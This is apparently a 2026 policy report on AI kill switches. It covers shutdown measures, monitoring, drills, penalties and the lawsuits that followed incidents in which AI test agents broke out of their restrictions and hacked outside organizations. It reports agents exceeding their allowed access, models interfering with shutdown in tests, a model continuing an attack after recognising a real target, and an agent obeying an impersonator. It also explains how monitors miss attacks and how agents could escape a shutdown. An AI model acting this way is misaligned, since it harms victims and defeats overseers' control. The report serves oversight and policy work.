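*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials need to work out before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which effective action would be least disruptive, who controls the means to take it, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. In this example, officials need the developer, two cloud providers and the bank to act, and the software company to warn the hospital. If they could reach only the developer, they could not get the whole order carried out.

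### Slowing, restricting or replacing a model

The AI Kill Switch Act lists milder measures for cases with evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. Each measure suits a different kind of danger.

Throttling limits how fast a model answers, how many people can use it or how much computing power it gets. This gives responders more time but is a poor way to stop a break-in. If 700 agents are attacking a company and the developer cuts their computing power by 90%, the attack slows, but a single agent with a working password may still do serious damage.

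Disabling a capability can mean removing a tool, such as the ability to run code, or blocking requests on a dangerous subject. Removing a tool is usually more dependable because ordinary software can enforce it. Blocking a subject often relies on a classifier, a program that judges each request, and users may learn to fool it. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and after the June directive Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method. Access returned in stages and was global again on July 1, according to Perez.

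Restrictions can fail, as OpenAI's controls on its test agents' internet access did. An inspector should therefore test whether a restriction works, and the developer should be ready to stop the model if the restriction fails.

Reverting to an earlier version keeps customers' services running. When Fable 5 went offline, sessions in progress failed, but new requests fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). This kind of fallback can keep an office assistant useful, but a hospital needs more assurance because the older model may summarize records differently or miss details the newer one caught. Reverting also achieves little if the older version has the same fault.

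#### Why the order preserves the weights and logs

A company that receives an order under the bill would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, so it could not delete the model to prevent a restart. According to the Office of Ted Lieu, preserving them would help investigators work out what happened. With the weights, investigators can run the model again in a sealed environment and see whether it repeats the behavior, rather than relying only on logs that the agents may have altered.

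Preserving the weights also prevents a company from destroying evidence of its own mistakes and makes a restart possible if the shutdown order turns out to be wrong. However, someone could steal the weights or secretly run them again. The developer could reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and giving an outside party part of the key, so that nobody could restart the model alone.

Cutting a server's power to stop a model can erase evidence held only in the server's memory, such as an agent's latest work. If it is safe to wait, responders should disconnect the server from the network and copy that data before turning it off.

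### Copies and agents outside the developer's control

To stop an open-weight model, authorities would have to approach each cloud company or other host, and they would probably never find many of the private copies. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* quotes TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, as saying the bill "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies beyond the reach of a US order.

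Stolen weights present the same physical problem, and the thief is also hiding. Changing passwords at the developer does not affect a copy that has already left. Investigators could trace where the files went, or ask cloud providers to look for customers running an unexplained large model. A frontier model needs expensive servers, which narrows the search. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the data centers used to train frontier models.

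Who can stop an agent on someone else's machine depends on where the model is running. Often the machine holds only a program that sends requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can stop the agent by refusing those requests. OpenAI's agents used a customer's application on Modal as a staging post, but OpenAI stopped them by ending the test runs on its own systems. If the machine holds a copy of the weights, only the machine's owner or host can stop the agent.

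Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. Any malicious software it installed or passwords it stole remain a danger, so victims need a warning even after a successful shutdown.

#### Disconnecting networks and power

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, on which each step becomes necessary if the ones before it fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
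|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
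| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or grid operator | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent has computing power abroad |

Cutting the electricity is one of the weakest safeguards, though people often imagine it as the final one. In two recent events, data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut a model's power fast enough. They warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

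A shutdown is easier if the model stays in known buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down systems confined to data centers as relatively straightforward. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. The 2026 cases partly support this, since there is no public evidence that any of the models copied its weights to an outside computer. But responders still had to know which local system to turn off.

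Controls built into chips could stop some copies of a model that its developer cannot. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid license. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests chips that stop unless they receive an authorized signal every minute. A thief who copied a model's weights would then struggle to run them on those chips. These controls would not affect chips already in use without them, and a fault in the signaling system could stop thousands of harmless services at once. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies the engineering work of building and integrating these mechanisms as the main barrier to their use.

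#### Services with no fallback

If a hospital has dismissed the staff who used to sort urgent cases and has no other software to do it, a shutdown could delay treatment within minutes. Exempting the hospital would leave part of a possibly dangerous model running.

Customers can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a second model or a manual procedure ready and practicing the switch to it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organizations to plan for the disruption a shutdown would cause to daily work. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says some companies have asked AI vendors for the contractual right to stop a system. That right helps if the vendor's system misbehaves, but not if the vendor has turned the system off.

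#### Models that interfere with a shutdown

Perez reviews tests in which some models interfered with instructions to shut down, but cautions that these tests, which often use artificial situations, show that such behavior is possible, not that it is common. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the claim that hard-to-stop models pose a catastrophic danger needs much more evidence, and that some proposed technical solutions would make models much less useful.

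A regulator can write a good rule without settling this dispute. The shutdown should rely on accounts, networks and servers that the model cannot change. These controls also work on a model that is simply broken, so they are worth having even if deliberate resistance turns out to be rare.

### How other industries test their stops

Nuclear reactors have a trip system that quickly inserts control rods to stop the chain reaction when measurements cross set limits. US rules require the system to act automatically, to fail safely if it loses power, and to allow testing while the reactor is running. It has several redundant channels, so staff can test one while the others remain ready. The plant's license sets how often they must run these tests.

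A failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey shows why inspectors need to check how a stop happened, as well as whether it happened. On February 25, 1983, the breakers that should have shut down one of its reactors automatically did not open, and an operator shut it down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators discovered that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment the automatic system should have. An AI company could make the same mistake if an agent finished its task just as staff pressed the stop button, and they assumed the button had worked.

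Stockbrokers need stops that work even faster. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that connect directly to exchanges to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be errors. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

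Knight Capital was subject to the rule when its trading software failed on August 1, 2012. In about 45 minutes, the software sent millions of unintended orders, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC later found that staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. An automated system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no adequate procedure for responding to such incidents. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which increased the losses.

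Knight's staff could have saved most of the money by disconnecting the system from the market at once, but they lost time trying to repair it while it was still trading. OpenAI's responders made a similar choice on June 27, 2026, when they let the hacking evaluation continue after an alert. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

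Practice can help even with the simplest controls. Perez describes how riders at a Boston-area station passed a man trapped on an escalator for more than 20 minutes in February 2026 without pressing the stop button. He later died, and the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When another rider was trapped on the same escalator in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with experience in other industries, where people often fail to use a stop control they have never practiced using.

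### What a testable standard would require

Existing AI rules give little detail on how to carry out a stop. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other governance documents and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on most of them, but it would require companies to act on an order only "as soon as practicable" and would not require drills. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting models down, but following them would be voluntary.

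#### A time limit for each step

A single deadline for the whole shutdown would be either too short for securing the weights or too long for stopping an attack. A standard could instead give a developer 30 minutes to cut its agents off from outside systems, four hours to end all customer access and internal use, and three days to account for every copy of the weights. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that four hours is realistic for ending customer access, although the public record does not show exactly when access ended. A regulator should adjust all three limits after the first drills.

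According to Scribner, OpenAI uses an AI monitor that checks agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparently dangerous behavior. Responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new default may matter more than the earlier alert, because it would have required staff to pause the test on June 27 unless they could show the alarm was false.

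A time limit that starts with an alert does not help if there is no alert. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected all ten times, and only eight were caught every time. A standard should therefore measure how long detection takes as well as how quickly staff respond.

#### Drills

A developer cannot reasonably turn off a public model for every customer several times a year. It can test one part at a time, as reactor operators do, for example by stopping the model in one cloud region while others handle the requests. It could test a complete shutdown on an internal model or before releasing a new model. Large customers, such as hospitals, should take part at least once a year to find out whether their fallbacks work before they have to depend on them.

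Some drills should be unannounced and include a problem that staff do not expect. An inspector could secretly start a harmless model on one of the company's unused servers and see whether staff find it. This would test whether the company's inventory is complete, which an ordinary check of listed servers cannot do.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for testing how models respond to a shutdown request in the middle of a realistic task. The method inserts the request into recordings of agents' work. The request carries a digital signature so that the model can distinguish a genuine instruction from text that an outsider planted in its data. The researchers applied the method to seven models, using programming tests and records of real software work. Regulators could require such tests, but a good score should not replace controls outside the model.

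Companies will be more willing to run hard drills if a failure does not bring an automatic penalty. The bill would help, because a technical defect fixed within 30 days of discovery would not count as a violation. Thirty days is sensible after a drill but much too long during an emergency, so the exception should not apply when a company fails to carry out an actual shutdown order.

#### Independent confirmation

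The bill sets no deadline for the Department of Homeland Security to verify a shutdown and does not specify what officials must check. For each step, a better standard would require evidence from at least one source outside the developer, such as cloud providers' server records or test requests from accounts the developer cannot identify.

The inspector's report should state what remains uncertain. An inspector can verify that the model has stopped on all 4,060 servers the company rented, but usually can't verify that it no longer exists anywhere. Inspectors should also return without warning a few weeks later, because a company could restart a model after passing the first check.

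#### Protection against misuse

A control that can stop a major AI service is also a target for criminals and foreign governments. Marlin warns that someone could steal it, hold it for ransom or fake a shutdown order. Attackers have already targeted safety systems in other industries. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Perez notes that they found the software only because it accidentally caused a shutdown.

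AI agents can also obey the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges.

Developers should confirm government shutdown orders through a second channel, such as a call to a number agreed in advance, and stopping a public service should require two authorized people. Developers should also log every use of the shutdown control where neither the model nor the person using the control can change the log. These checks take a few minutes, a reasonable delay when a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks.

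The barrier to stopping an internal test should be much lower, because stopping one by mistake usually wastes only some computing time. Any employee who sees an agent reach the internet without permission should be able to pause the test without anyone else's approval. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone who is not running it.

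## Penalties and the first enforcement cases

A large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The European Union can fine the same company hundreds of times as much. As of early December 2026, no authority is publicly known to have fined a developer under any of the frontier AI laws. But California has sued OpenAI under older laws, and the European Commission may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

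The table compares the maximum penalties with OpenAI's revenue, which The Wall Street Journal put at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is about $137 million a day.

| Law or bill | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Compared with OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New York's attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 10 minutes, or half an hour |
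| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders | 1.5% or 15% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal government, and state attorneys general that opt in | $10 million a day, plus criminal penalties | 7% of each day's revenue |

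In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly, so the state's lawyers do not have to wait for another agency to pass on the evidence.

The penalty under California's SB 53 depends on how severe the violation is. The attorney general can seek it when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The law does not specify how to count violations. A company that ignored a promised safeguard for three months might have committed one violation, or about ninety if each day counts separately.

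The European Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The 3% limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. If OpenAI's turnover was $20 billion in the previous year and $50 billion in the current one, the limit would be $600 million rather than $1.5 billion. The same limit applies to a company that refuses a formal request for information or answers it misleadingly.

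Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the higher daily rate covers everything a company must do after an emergency order. A developer that shut down its model but failed to preserve the weights or warn its users could face penalties of $20 million a day. The House text requires the Secretary to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a penalty, and to consider the company's culpability, earlier violations, good-faith efforts and any voluntary disclosure of the violation. Counting voluntary disclosure gives companies a reason to come forward, but the bill sets no fixed reduction for it, so a company could not know in advance how much it would lower the penalty.

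The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties could matter more than its fines if prosecutors charged individuals, because an executive cannot treat a criminal conviction as a business expense the way a company can treat a fine.

### Thirty days to fix a violation

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a trivial ("de minimis") violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A violation that results from a technical defect also does not count if the company fixes the defect in the same time.

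The clause is most useful after drills. Without it, a company could owe up to $42 million if a drill revealed a fault that took three weeks to fix.

The clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If a software bug kept a model running for 25 days after an emergency order to stop it, the maximum fine would be $500 million, but the company could argue that it owed nothing because the bug was a technical defect. The Secretary could answer that the company should have found another way to stop the model, such as disconnecting the servers. That is a good argument, but the wording of the clause gives the company a reasonable one too.

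Late reports raise a similar problem. If a late report counts as a trivial, or "de minimis", violation, a company that notices on day 16 that it has missed the bill's 15-day deadline would have another 30 days to file, tripling the time allowed. The bill does not define "de minimis" or prevent a company from using the clause repeatedly.

Congress could solve both problems by limiting the clause to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability. It could also require a company to tell the government about a defect as soon as it finds one. Officials would then know during those 30 days that they could not rely on the company's shutdown system.

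### Whether silence pays

A company deciding whether to report an incident can compare the cost of reporting with the expected penalty for not reporting, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. That chance is usually much lower than the chance that someone discovers the incident, because an authority must learn about the incident, prove that the law required a report, and decide that the case is worth bringing. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the company pays one time in eight, and a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $125,000.

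Suppose reporting an incident would delay a new model by one day, and the model would bring in 5% of OpenAI's revenue. The delay would cost about $7 million. Under SB 53, a company that cared only about the fine would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to be caught.

Daily fines change the result because they grow while the company waits. Researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI 122 days after RubyGems announced it. If a company knew about such an incident from the first day and said nothing for 122 days, its report under the AI Kill Switch Act would be 107 days late. The maximum fine would be $214 million, assuming each late day counts as a violation. A 3.3% chance of paying that much would outweigh the $7 million gain.

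The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, so a chance of about 0.5% would be enough. But regulators rarely start with the maximum. If the company expected a $50 million fine, the chance would have to be 14%.

The same reasoning applies to a company considering whether to defy a shutdown order. A fine of $20 million a day is less than OpenAI earns daily from any model that brings in more than about 15% of its current revenue. The Secretary could also refer the case to the U.S. Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. Defying the injunction would risk contempt of court, which is probably a stronger threat than the daily fine.

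#### What the arithmetic leaves out

A company that pauses a model loses less than the revenue figures suggest, because it also saves the cost of running the model. Some sales may also be postponed rather than lost.

Penalties for repeated violations add up slowly at California's rate. According to the state's allegations, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If all of the 53 or more other incidents were reportable and OpenAI reported none, penalties of $1 million each would total about nine hours of its revenue. Most of those incidents probably fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

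Lawsuits and reputational damage may cost a company far more than the fines. Concealing an incident usually makes both worse, and because California keeps incident reports confidential, an early report need not cause bad publicity. But a company can also suffer for being candid. The state's complaint against OpenAI now includes the company's own count of its losses of control, and a developer that had never kept a count would have had none to hand over.

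Fines alone do not explain how companies behaved in 2026 either. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of break-ins that SB 53 probably did not require them to report. They may have wanted to warn others, keep customers' trust or tell the story before someone else did. Fines matter most when a company lacks those motives or thinks nobody will trace the incident.

Penalties also deter less when the possible harm is greater than everything the company owns. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites against Anthropic the company's November warning to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer facing damages of that size would be bankrupt with or without a fine. Regulators therefore need penalties that apply earlier, when a company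 skips a safeguard or hides a near miss.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a safety framework rather than an incident report. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that breaks its own framework can violate SB 53 even if nothing goes wrong.

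OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

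OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in the company's tests, and that internal experts agreed.

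This defense has two weak points. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI published its clarification with the model instead of correcting the framework beforehand. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework but requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If the safety report changed what the framework required, OpenAI should have amended the framework.

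Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the wording ambiguous. If it was, a court would have to decide who should bear the consequences, because SB 53 does not settle this. In contract disputes, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it. Applying that rule here would encourage developers to write precise frameworks rather than benefit from vague ones. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

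The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nolan reported that the penalties could reach millions of dollars, but at $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove several violations. The complaint has not led to any public ruling on what the framework required.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law. On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

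The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law as the basis for the case, not SB 53. This helps the state because neither of these older laws requires it to prove that a critical safety incident occurred, and Cal OES had already said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

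The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its internal policies and going ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed.

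A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone whose computer is connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. Public nuisance is the more novel claim. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organizations rather than the public as a whole, and that those organizations can sue for themselves. The number of incidents helps the state, because a pattern of break-ins looks more like a public danger than a single break-in does.

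The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CNBC it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

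Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control, and the difference could become important. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the account OpenAI published in August, its own staff found agents at work on July 19 and then contacted Hugging Face. Internal messages and alerts should show which version is right.

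#### What California could win

The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of any money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits from the alleged violations. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face counted as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe up to $1.75 million. If the court instead counted each misled customer, and there were one million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

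In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was large because the penalty was $1,250 per violation and the case involved a very large number of brochures and other marketing materials. California would have a stronger claim to a large fine against OpenAI if it could show that many customers saw the company's safety assurances than if it relied on the number of break-ins.

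The court orders Bonta is seeking could matter more than the money. SB 53's penalty provision allows only fines, but a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests properly or monitor them around the clock, and could punish the company for disobeying. The judge would need expert help to write such an order, however, and a requirement that suits this year's models could be out of date before the case ends.

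The case is at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether any of the allegations are true. OpenAI says it will keep working with the attorney general's office.

### Lawsuits elsewhere

States without a frontier AI law can still use consumer protection law. In August, a coalition of attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI had "released" the research model, although the company never meant to release it. The mistake shows how hard it can be for officials outside the company to follow an incident.

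Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, before the Hugging Face breach. The suit concerns ChatGPT's safety for the public and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's rate under the Unfair Competition Law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing Altman personally also puts pressure on him, because he cannot simply pass the cost on to shareholders.

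On November 12, four advocacy groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also used four days later. The groups want court orders, not fines. Their complaint cites press reports of further incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups may struggle to get a ruling on these events because private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, can use the law only if they have lost money or property through the practice.

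### The European Commission's inquiries

According to a Euronews report in October, cited by Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, and one question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

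The Commission also asked whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organizations. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

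People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then not have to settle whether a break-in is a "serious incident", because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is separate from the duty to report. The main weakness of this approach is the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers think covers the tests. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions, so their defense is not yet public.

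The break-ins happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, so the companies could also object that it cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied, and that a company that still had not assessed the risk properly in August was breaking the law then too. This reply is strongest if the Commission can point to specific failures after August 2.

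If either company's October answer to the Commission's requests was false or incomplete, the Commission could fine the company for that answer without deciding whether the July tests were illegal. The companies could still dispute whether the Commission was entitled to ask about an unreleased model.

Both companies had told the Commission about their break-ins. If the Commission fines them but takes no action against companies that stayed silent, other developers will have less reason to report incidents.

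### Computer crime law

A person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did could face prosecution, but it is uncertain whether computer crime law applies to OpenAI. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. OpenAI intended its agents to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face, and a model's goals may not count as the company's intent.

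Prosecutors could cite the warnings in May and June to argue that staff consciously ignored the danger. That might show recklessness, but the federal law generally requires the access itself to be intentional. California's hacking law poses a similar problem because it requires a person to act knowingly. Victims can sue under both laws but would face the same problem. In an ordinary negligence claim, they would have to prove only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss for which the law allows compensation, not that it meant to break in.

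A criminal case would be much stronger if employees knew that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue. No public evidence so far shows that this happened at OpenAI or Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real, but no court has decided whether a model's conclusions count as its company's knowledge.
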